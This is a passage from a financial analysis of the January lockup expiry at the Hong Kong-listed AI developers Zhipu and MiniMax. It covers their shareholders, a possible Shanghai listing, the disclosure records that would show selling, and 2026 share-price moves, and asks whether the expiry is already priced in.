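Venture funds are the most likely sellers because they often have to close about ten years after they start. Few of Zhipu's backers can be near that deadline yet, though. The company was founded in June 2019, according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), so even its first investors will have held their shares for at most seven and a half years by January. Most funds can choose when to sell, but January is their first chance to return cash from the Hong Kong listing to their own investors.

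Legend Capital, the largest outside holder in the tranche, has 27,109,120 H shares. Its gain can be worked out roughly from public numbers:

| Legend Capital's stake | Price per share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| At the issue price | HK$116.20 | HK$3.15 billion |
| At the June peak | HK$2,980 | HK$80.8 billion |
| On 27 November | HK$350.40 | HK$9.50 billion |

Early investors generally paid less than the issue price. If Legend did too, it had gained at least HK$6.35 billion by 27 November, before tax and fees. The lockup kept it from selling at the peak, when the stake was worth more than eight times as much. Some funds will want to sell before their gains shrink further, while others may wait for a recovery.

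The case for waiting to sell is better than it was in the summer. In June, 虎嗅网 calculated that Zhipu's market value was about 500 times its annual recurring revenue, meaning a year's income at the current rate of sales. By September the company expected that revenue to reach US$3 billion by the end of 2026, up from an earlier forecast of US$2.4 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast After USD5 Billion*. At the 27 November share price, the company was worth about US$22 billion, or seven times the forecast. A fund that thought the shares far too expensive in June could reasonably think they are undervalued now. But the shares have lost more than half their value since Zhipu raised the forecast, so plenty of investors either doubt it or are worried about something other than revenue.

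A large fund would probably sell in a block, and the September placement gives an idea of the discount. Zhipu priced those shares 9.96% below the last close and almost 20% below the average close of the previous five days, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). If Legend sold its whole stake at 10% below the 27 November price, it would receive HK$8.55 billion and still be at least HK$5.4 billion ahead.

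Buyers may be harder to find than in September, when investors put HK$15.7 billion into the placement. That sum would buy a quarter of the January tranche at the 27 November price. By that date the September investors had lost 51% of their money, so they would probably want a bigger discount to buy another block.

Some MiniMax shareholders whose lockups ended earlier now have a much weaker profit motive to sell. In June, 虎嗅网 expected MiniMax's financial investors to sell because the shares had more than tripled since the listing. By 27 November the shares were a third below the HK$165 issue price, so cornerstone investors who had kept theirs had losses on paper. Those who invested before the IPO may still be in profit.

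### State-backed funds and corporate partners

At least four holders in Zhipu's January tranche look state-backed, judging by their names: the Haihe fund from Tianjin, Zhuhai Huafa, Zhongguancun Science City and the Artificial Intelligence Fund. Together they hold 13.6 million H shares. 虎嗅网 argues that state-backed investors have less reason to sell and face tighter constraints, because they buy partly to support an industry. It made this argument about JSC, the largest cornerstone investor, whose parent is a Beijing state-owned financial group.

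These holders' preparations for the listing fit that view. Haihe, Huafa and Zhongguancun each converted only 30% of their shares into H shares, so they can't have planned to sell their whole stakes quickly. Their managers may also find it awkward to explain selling at an eighth of June's price. But state funds have closing dates too, and a local government that needs money can decide to sell a strategic holding.

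Meituan and Tencent have 24.2 million H shares between them, about 14% of the tranche. Meituan's stake was worth HK$6.0 billion on 27 November. Both companies converted their entire stakes, so they can sell whenever they like. They may value a close relationship with an AI supplier more than the cash, though both also develop large models of their own.

### What the July promises were worth

In July, investors in both companies said they would keep their shares, but the wording was weak. According to 吕 and 刘, JSC said on the evening of 7 July that it was willing to continue holding Zhipu because it was optimistic about the company's future. The investment firms WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital said much the same, as did Lingyunguang. As reported, none named an end date, a minimum number of shares or any penalty for selling.

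MiniMax told a reporter that more than 80% of its pre-IPO and cornerstone shareholders had said they would keep holding their shares, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax解禁前夕 超八成Pre IPO及基石股东表态长期持有*. They included Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG, the investment firms Boyu, Aspex and Janchor, and an investment arm of China Life. The article mentions no binding undertaking and doesn't make clear whether the 80% refers to shareholders or shares.

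If the 80% figure refers to shares, the other 20% of the July tranche was about 29 million shares, more than the total traded on 9 July. MiniMax could therefore have fallen 18% even if every investor on the list kept its promise.

Keeping the promises would have been expensive. JSC paid HK$1.39 billion for its 11,985,900 offering shares. They were worth HK$21.9 billion at the close on 8 July, the first day it could sell, and HK$4.2 billion on 27 November. If JSC has kept them all, its gain as of 27 November was HK$2.8 billion, which is HK$17.7 billion less than if it had sold at the 8 July closing price.

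For most of these investors, public filings can't show whether they sold. Hong Kong requires disclosure only from holders of at least 5% of a class of shares. At MiniMax, Alibaba holds more than 14% of the Class A shares and miHoYo about 6.6%, based on the listing-day share count, so large sales by either would appear in the exchange's disclosure database. WT, Optimas and Lingyunguang have stakes below that threshold at Zhipu, as does IDG at MiniMax. The investors who bought more MiniMax shares in the July placement gave stronger evidence of their intentions, because they put new money at risk.

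The July promises mostly covered shares that came free in July, so they are little help in predicting sales from the January tranche. Lingyunguang is an exception because it also has old shares that stay locked until January. Some of the Beijing state funds behind JSC are also exceptions, as they seem to be pre-IPO investors in their own right. Legend, Meituan and the other large January holders have made no known promise. They could still make one very late, as JSC did the evening before its lockup ended. Such a promise would be worth little unless it gave a number of shares and an end date, and someone had the power to enforce it.

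Company buybacks look unlikely to absorb the selling. Zhipu held no treasury shares (shares a company has bought back and kept) at the end of November, and its share count didn't change during the month. MiniMax's share count was the same on 11 November as at the end of October. Zhipu could in theory buy back all 41.7 million shares from its two placements for HK$14.6 billion, less than a third of the HK$47.1 billion it sold them for. But it raised that money mainly to pay for computing power and new models, and it has the bond to repay.

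### How a Shanghai listing would change the supply

Both companies are preparing for a second listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. The listings would bring new lockups, but these would affect Zhipu's unlisted shares much more than the H shares that unlock in January.

When a mainland company with H shares lists in Shanghai, its unlisted shares normally become A shares, which trade on the mainland exchanges. Existing holders can't sell them for a year after the Shanghai listing, and controlling shareholders can't for three. The STAR Market's rules are stricter for a company that lists while losing money. While it remains unprofitable, its controllers can't sell their pre-listing shares for three full financial years, and in the fourth and fifth years they can sell no more than 2% of the company a year. Directors, senior managers and key technical staff also have to wait three full years unless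 the company becomes profitable sooner.

Zhipu lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, so the stricter rules would probably apply. If it listed in Shanghai in mid-2027 and kept losing money, its founders couldn't start selling their A shares until 2031.

Mainland lockups don't normally cover H shares, which stay in Hong Kong, so Legend could keep selling its H shares after a Shanghai listing. The controllers might have to promise to hold their H shares too, but at Zhipu that would affect only the 10.0 million in the staff vehicles.

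The Shanghai listing could still reduce supply in Hong Kong indirectly. Mainland investors usually pay more for a company's A shares than Hong Kong investors pay for its H shares. Holders of unlisted shares may therefore prefer to wait for the listing, even with another year's lockup, rather than convert their shares and sell them in Hong Kong. That may be why the number of unlisted shares hasn't changed since January 2026. If Zhipu gave up on the listing, the owners of 224.5 million unlisted shares would have much more reason to convert them.

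The progress of the application is therefore relevant to the overhang. Before a company applies to list on the mainland, a securities firm must prepare it in a process called tutoring, and the regulator then checks the result.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu's STAR Market plan |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Announces that the board has approved a plan to raise 15 billion yuan |
| 17 June | Tutoring reaches the regulator's final check |
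| 22 June | Shareholders approve the plan |
| 7 July | Denies having withdrawn and says the tutoring is complete |
| 17 September | Yicai Global still describes the listing as a plan |

On the day in June when the tutoring reached its final check, the head of the China Securities Regulatory Commission said it would open the STAR Market's "fifth listing standard" to AI companies, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). This standard lets companies list without profits, and until then mostly drug developers had used it. 虎嗅网 expected Zhipu to use it and took the quick progress as a sign that approval would go smoothly.

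Rumours that Zhipu had withdrawn from the tutoring stage of an A-share listing surfaced the day before its cornerstone lockup ended. The company called them seriously untrue and promised to announce any major developments, according to *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻* (可, 2026). Tutoring is the last formal stage the company is known to have confirmed. The November shareholder vote may mean it still plans to list, because the vote confirmed its dealings with related parties for the nine months to 30 September, and companies often get such approvals in order before a mainland application. Even so, the exchange's review and the regulator's registration usually take months, so a Shanghai listing before 8 January looks impossible.

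MiniMax is further behind on its A-share listing. It signed its tutoring agreement on 29 May, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*, and was still at that stage in late June, the latest date for which its status is clear. As a Cayman Islands company already listed abroad, it must also meet different listing requirements. According to 虎嗅网, it needs either a market value above 200 billion yuan, or one above 20 billion yuan and recognition that its own technology leads internationally.

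MiniMax was worth about 33 billion yuan at the 27 November price. It would need a share price of roughly HK$667, six times as high, to pass the first test, so it must rely on the second, which depends on the authorities' judgement of its technology. The new M4 model may help. A Shanghai listing would probably create new A shares and leave existing shares in Hong Kong, giving MiniMax's current holders no obvious other way to sell. The founders may face new lockups, but these are too far off to affect the January expiry.

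### How to see whether selling has begun

No single public record will show how many of the newly released shares holders have sold. Several records each give part of the answer:

| Record | When it appears | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large holders' disclosure notices | Within three business days | Sales that take a holding of 5% or more past a whole percentage point | Smaller holders, and sales that don't cross a whole percentage point |
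| Directors' disclosure notices | Within three business days | Any sale by a director or chief executive, whatever its size | Staff who aren't directors |
| Clearing-system holdings | Daily, but two trading days behind sales | How many shares each broker or custodian holds | The owners' names, and whether a transfer was a sale |
| Block trades | Usually the same day or the next morning | The size and price of large private deals | Often the seller's name |
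| Short-selling turnover | Twice each trading day | The value of shares sold short | How many shares short sellers have bought back |
| Monthly return | By 5 February for January | Conversions, new shares and buybacks | Trades between investors |

A large Zhipu holder that sells on Friday 8 January must file its notice by Wednesday the 13th. A MiniMax director who sells on Monday the 11th must file by Thursday the 14th.

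Hong Kong calculates the 5% threshold separately for H shares, so at Zhipu it comes to about 13.2 million shares. Legend's three funds together hold 10.3% of the H shares. They would have to file a notice after selling about 800,000 shares, because that would take them below 10%. They could then sell another 2.6 million before having to file again. Meituan holds 6.5% and could sell 1.4 million shares before its first notice.

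The only other holder in the January tranche that clearly exceeds the threshold is the pair of Shanghai companies Yunya and Feiya, and only if they count as one. Excluding these three holders and the staff vehicles, about 108 million H shares, or 60% of the tranche, belong to investors who probably don't have to report sales, though some of the state funds may have to if their shares are counted together with JSC's. Few or no reported sales in mid-January would therefore not mean that holders had kept their shares.

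The clearing-system records are more useful for tracking the smaller funds. Holders often keep locked shares outside the system and must move them to a broker or custodian before selling on the exchange. If the number of Zhipu H shares in the system jumps after 8 January, early investors are probably getting ready to sell. The jump alone doesn't prove a sale, because a fund may also move shares to lend them or use them as security for a loan. The evidence of selling is stronger if the shares then spread from one custodian to many brokers while trading volume stays high. Sales on 8 January won't appear in the records until they settle on Tuesday the 12th.

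News outlets often report block trades, because the banks arranging them have to contact possible buyers. The exchange's trade records also mark deals that brokers have agreed privately. A reported discount well above 10% would suggest that buyers expect more blocks.

Short selling can look like selling by early investors, since both raise volume and push the price down. The exchange's daily short-selling figures help separate them. If short sales are an unusually large share of turnover on 8 January, the price could fall sharply with hardly any early investors selling. The Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, also publishes weekly totals of large short positions, which show whether short sellers have since bought back shares. Those totals come out about a week late, so figures for the first day of trading after the lockup expires won't be available until mid-January.

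## How October 2026 commentary treated the January date

Reporters rarely mentioned the January expiry when explaining why Zhipu and MiniMax fell in October 2026. They blamed price cuts, weak models and a slump in Chinese technology shares. No analyst or fund manager appears to have discussed the January date on the record that month. Investors may have allowed for it anyway, because Zhipu had published the date the day before it listed. But share prices since July provide little evidence that the expiry was the main cause of the fall.

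### Prices from October to early December

Both stocks fell through most of October and November. On the afternoon of 2 October each was down more than 5%, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型双雄，股价跌超5%* (2026). 第一财经 reported that Zhipu dropped below HK$500 on 20 October, and 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026) reported that MiniMax was down 7% at about the same time. Two days later MiniMax closed below its HK$165 issue price for the first time. On the morning of 30 October Zhipu fell more than 10% and MiniMax more than 6%, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型概念股走弱 智谱盘中跌超10%* (2026).

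| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, close | about HK$496 | about HK$172 |
| 22 October, low | HK$447 | HK$158.10 |
| 22 October, close | HK$460.80 | HK$160.70 |
| 26 November, close | about HK$293 | – |
| 27 November, just before the close | HK$350.40 | HK$111.20 |

The approximate prices come from the next day's price and percentage change.

The shares were still falling on 23 November, when MiniMax lost 7.03% and Zhipu 6.65% in early trading, according to 钛媒体's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%*. Zhipu then gained almost 20% on 27 November, and MiniMax gained about 39% over 3 and 4 December, around the release of its M4 model. If MiniMax shares had still been trading at HK$111.20 on 2 December, that gain would have taken them to about HK$155, not far below their issue price.

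### Checking the US$150 billion figure

Reports in October said the two companies had lost a combined US$150 billion in market value from their post-listing highs. It isn't clear who first calculated the figure, or how. The table below recalculates it using each share's highest intraday price and an exchange rate of HK$7.80 to the US dollar.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the intraday peak | HK$1,329 billion | HK$417 billion | HK$1,746 billion |
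| Value at the close on 22 October | HK$225 billion | HK$57 billion | HK$281 billion |
| Loss | HK$1,104 billion | HK$360 billion | HK$1,464 billion |
| Loss in US dollars | US$142 billion | US$46 billion | US$188 billion |

The result is US$38 billion too high. Based on the market values in TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), the loss from intraday peaks had already reached US$148 billion on 17 July.

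Closing highs fit much better, because they exclude intraday spikes. 凤凰网's *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) gives MiniMax's gain at its March high as 650%, which implies a price of HK$1,237.50. That is probably its highest close, since the intraday peak of HK$1,330 was a gain of 706%. On this basis, MiniMax had lost about US$42 billion by 22 October. Zhipu's highest close would have to be roughly HK$2,400 to account for the rest, which is plausible because 虎嗅网 valued the company at about HK$1 trillion in late June, or around HK$2,240 a share.

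So the US$150 billion figure is probably based on closing highs. The HK$900 billion loss that 吕 and 刘 reported in July isn't comparable because it is measured from Zhipu's intraday peak.

Few shareholders could have avoided the loss by selling at the top. At their peaks, the two free floats were worth only about HK$74 billion, and lockups covered nearly all the other shares. The peaks came three months apart, so the companies were never worth a combined HK$1.75 trillion. Between 22 October and 27 November, the companies lost another HK$71 billion (about US$9 billion) in market value.

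### What reporters blamed in October

The fullest explanations of MiniMax's fall appeared on 22 October, when its shares dropped below their issue price. 杨子锐, a reporter at Caixin, pointed to the company's long wait for a strong new model and a worldwide fall in technology shares. The AI research institute at 凤凰网 blamed cheap new models in China and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic abroad. In Hong Kong, now財經's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價* attributed the fall to bad news about AI and a weak market.

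Two reports that day mentioned lockups but not the January date. The research centre at 东方财富网 wrote mainly about the price war, but also cited "heavy" pressure from expiries and hesitation among mainland investors who buy Hong Kong shares. 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) linked falls in several other new listings partly to the end of cornerstone lockups, but for MiniMax it stressed high spending and distant profits.

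Reporters had named the January date months earlier, including Sun in June and 吕 and 刘 in July. Commentators that summer often blamed lockups for falling share prices. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* that the July expiry set off new selling. 沈萌, a director at the investment firm 香颂资本, told 吕 and 刘 that expected expiries would speed up the fall in Hong Kong's AI shares.

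Timing probably explains much of the change by October. Caixin ran its June headline about the approaching expiries 26 days before the first one. The equivalent date for Zhipu's January expiry is 13 December, so the silence up to early December is unsurprising. It is also weak evidence of what investors were doing, since a fund can sell shares because of a lockup without saying so publicly.

### New share sales

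In a 14 September headline, 第一财经 blamed a sharp fall in both companies' shares on new fundraising and signs of a "slowdown" at large foreign AI companies. Zhipu was then selling shares for the second time in just over two months.

Buyers in both companies' placements quickly lost money. 杨 calculated in *314亿配售后七天浮亏44%* that Zhipu's July investors, who paid HK$1,588 a share, were down 44% a week after the deal closed. Buyers in MiniMax's placement were down 28% on the same day. Investors who bought Zhipu shares at HK$714 in September had lost 35% by 22 October. Such losses can make investors wary of buying either company's shares.

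The new shares explain much less. Zhipu's September placement increased its share count by 4.7%, and the company received cash in return. MiniMax didn't sell shares in September, but its stock fell too. Neither company appears to have issued shares in October, so fundraising was at most a lingering worry that month.

### Weak models and falling prices

New models have moved both companies' shares sharply. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and by midday on the 18th its shares were down 16.63%. 第一财经 reported that investors had hoped for a larger flagship model, but GLM-5.3 was the same size as GLM-5.2 and improved only through further training. Goldman Sachs called it another major leap for Chinese AI but kept its neutral rating on the shares.

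A rival's success can hurt the two companies' share prices just as much. On 17 July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Zhipu closed down 28.49% and MiniMax 15.62%. Chip shares were already falling, and Fortune (2026) reported same-day drops of 7% at the chipmaker TSMC and 9% at the investment group SoftBank, but Zhipu's fall was several times as large.

The evidence is more mixed for MiniMax's October model, M3.1 Flash. 凤凰网 reported that it had failed to win over investors, but now財經 reported that large brokers liked it and thought it would help MiniMax earn money sooner. Investors may have worried more about its price than its quality.

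东方财富网 and TMTPost describe a run of price cuts before the October fall:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Zhipu | Prices GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of GLM-5.3, or a twentieth during a promotion |
| 10 September | DeepSeek | Releases V4.1 Flash and cuts prices again |
| 23 September | OpenAI | Halves its developer prices with the release of GPT-6 |
| 19 October | MiniMax | Launches M3.1 Flash, which it says costs 70% less to use than its predecessor |

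If a customer's bill falls by 70%, usage has to grow to 3.3 times its old level to keep revenue the same. Usage may well grow that much, but investors have to guess. The change matters more for Zhipu's share price because investors had paid extra for its ability to raise prices without losing customers.

Price competition had not yet hurt the reported numbers. MiniMax's revenue rose 283.1% to about US$120 million in the first half of 2026, although it lost US$358 million, according to 证券时报. Zhipu raised its revenue forecast in September, after DeepSeek's latest price cut. The price-competition explanation therefore depends on expected revenue, and the shares could recover quickly if sales hold up.

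### The slump in Chinese AI shares

MiniMax fell below its issue price on the day the CSI 300, an index of the largest mainland companies, entered a bear market. Mainland shares had lost US$2.4 trillion since May, ChinaTechNews reported on 27 October in *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026). Investors doubted that China's AI boom would make money. Oil above US$111 a barrel and ten-year US bond yields near 5% were hurting risky investments everywhere. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares and 57% of trading.

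The wider fall in mainland technology shares explains much of MiniMax's decline. The STAR 50, an index of mainland technology companies, fell 40% in the four months to late October, and MiniMax fell 40% between 10 July, after its placement, and 22 October. Zhipu fell 72% between the same dates, so its fall needs a further explanation.

A larger January overhang could be part of the reason, but Zhipu's shares were also so expensive that they could fall a long way without a lockup expiry. On 10 July they still traded at 14 times their issue price, while MiniMax's traded at 1.6 times. According to 虎嗅网, Zhipu was valued in June at about 500 times annual recurring revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic.

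### What "priced in" means

An event is priced in when the share price already reflects what investors expect from it. Suppose a share trades at HK$100 and everyone knows that a lockup expiry in a month will cut the price to HK$90. Owners would sell now, and buyers would refuse to pay HK$100 for a share they could buy for HK$90 a month later. The price would fall to about HK$90 straight away and would not move when the lockup expired.

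Nobody knows how much holders will sell. If investors think the price is equally likely to be HK$80 after heavy selling or HK$100 after almost no selling, they should pay about HK$90 today. The price then moves HK$10 up or down on the expiry date or soon after. An expiry can therefore be fully priced in and still cause a large move, but investors can't predict its direction.

High borrowing costs can delay the adjustment by keeping short sellers out. If borrowing shares costs 30% a year, a short sale held for six weeks costs about 3.5%. That would use up most of the gain from a 4% fall, roughly the typical three-month drop after Hong Kong expiries.

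About 85 million Zhipu shares can now trade, nearly five times as many as before the July expiry, and owners worried about the January expiry can sell theirs without borrowing any. The price is therefore more likely to reflect the January expiry in advance than it was to reflect the July one.

Shares can still fall around a lockup expiry when investors know the date in advance. At the software company Manycore (群核科技), lockups on 1.599 billion shares, or 92.64% of the company, ended on 19 October. Management promised on the 20th not to sell for 12 months, but the shares kept falling. 证券时报 reported that by the 22nd they had lost more than half their value since the start of the month.

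Manycore is a warning for Zhipu, though an imperfect comparison. Its lockup release was about 13 times as large as the rest of its shares combined, while Zhipu's tradable January tranche is 2.1 times its free float. Manycore's business was also much weaker, with revenue up only 1.5% in the first half of 2026. Most of its cornerstone investors were losing money when their lockup ended, so paper losses don't guarantee that holders will wait.

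A small sale can also hurt the share price if the seller is an important insider. On 22 October the toymaker Bloks (布鲁可) fell by more than 20% after a company in its controlling shareholder's group sold 1.56% of the shares for about HK$251 million. Investors can't know which insiders will sell in January, though they can allow for the number of shares that come free.

### The case for a recovery after January

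A lockup expiry can also lift a share price. Before the date, some investors avoid the stock because they fear a wave of selling, and others sell it short. Once holders have decided whether to sell, both groups may buy. Bank of America's June buy rating on MiniMax, which 张 reported, was based on roughly this view.

For a few weeks this looked right. MiniMax fell to HK$193.10 on 20 July, then rose to about HK$334 by the day before its August fall, calculated from the price and percentage drop that 第一财经 reported. That was 12% above its close on the day the July lockup ended, even though the company had since sold 35.6 million new shares. Selling by early investors can't have been keeping the price down much by then.

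The end of MiniMax's lockup may have removed one reason not to buy its shares, but it wasn't the only reason they rose. Zhipu's shares also recovered in those weeks, from HK$890.50 to about HK$1,200. By late October both stocks had lost these gains and more.

The relief would probably be less complete at Zhipu, where holders could still convert their unlisted shares into H shares.

### How to test whether January is priced in

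Comparing the two companies is a crude test of whether fear of the January expiry hurt their shares. Zhipu's January tranche is much larger than MiniMax's relative to free float, so that fear should have hurt Zhipu's more, especially as the date approached.

| Period in 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July to 22 October | −72% | −40% |
| 22 October to 27 November | −24% | −31% |
| 3 and 4 December | about +5% | about +39% |

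Zhipu did far worse than MiniMax until October but slightly better over the next five weeks. If the January date had been driving the shares, the reverse would be more likely, though investors could have priced in the expiry early. M4 explains most of the difference in December.

A better test uses abnormal returns against the Hang Seng Tech Index, adjusted for how strongly each share usually reacts to the market:

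Abnormal return = share's return − (usual sensitivity × index's return)

On the morning of 22 October, MiniMax fell by as much as 7.33% while the index was down 3.65% at 3,849.12, according to 金融界's *MiniMax跌破发行价，跌幅一度达7.33%* (2026). The market would account for the whole fall if MiniMax normally moves twice as much as the index, but only about half if it moves one for one. This sensitivity should be estimated from a few months of daily returns, excluding the July expiries and the placements.

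For January, it would make sense to add up the daily abnormal returns separately for two periods, mid-December to 7 January and 8 January to the end of the month.

| Against the index before 8 January | Against the index afterwards | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Little change | Investors had priced the expiry in |
| Falls | Rises | They had feared more selling than came |
| Little change | Falls | They had not allowed for enough selling |
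| Little change | Little change | The expiry had little effect on the price |

With shares this volatile, only a large difference would mean much, and a new model or placement in either period would spoil the comparison.

Similar companies' share prices can help show which moves are industry-wide. On 23 November the chip designers GigaDevice and Biren fell 5.47% and 4.48%, so most of Zhipu's 6.65% loss that morning probably had nothing to do with its lockup. Biren is a less useful comparison for January because it listed in Hong Kong just before Zhipu and, as a mainland company, should have its own one-year lockups ending within days of Zhipu's.

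Short selling gives more direct evidence of bets on the expiry, but traders also short shares for other reasons. 新浪财富汇's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水？* (2026) reports that traders sold 885,200 Zhipu shares short on 14 August, worth HK$1.16 billion and the most since 9 July. The article compiles other reports, so these numbers need checking against exchange records. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 the same day, and many of those sellers were probably betting against the model. It would be better evidence of bets on the expiry if outstanding short positions rose steadily from mid-December with no bad news about the company. If they jump only after 8 January, when more shares become available to borrow, high borrowing costs had probably kept some sellers out.

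Target prices can help separate worries about the business from worries about the supply of shares. Analysts usually base targets on expected sales and profits, so they should cut them when the business disappoints but not just because a lockup is ending. If a share falls while forecasts and targets hold steady, the cause may be worry about the coming supply of shares, or simply a weak market. Old targets are no use for this comparison. By 22 October, Zhipu was trading at less than a quarter of JPMorgan's July target of HK$2,000, and MiniMax at 30% of Citi's HK$533.

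Zhipu's September revenue forecast allows a rough version of this test. The company was worth about 16 times the forecast just before that month's share placement, but only about seven times by 27 November. The prospect of share sales in January could have contributed to the drop, but so could the price war, the slump in Chinese AI shares and doubts about the forecast.
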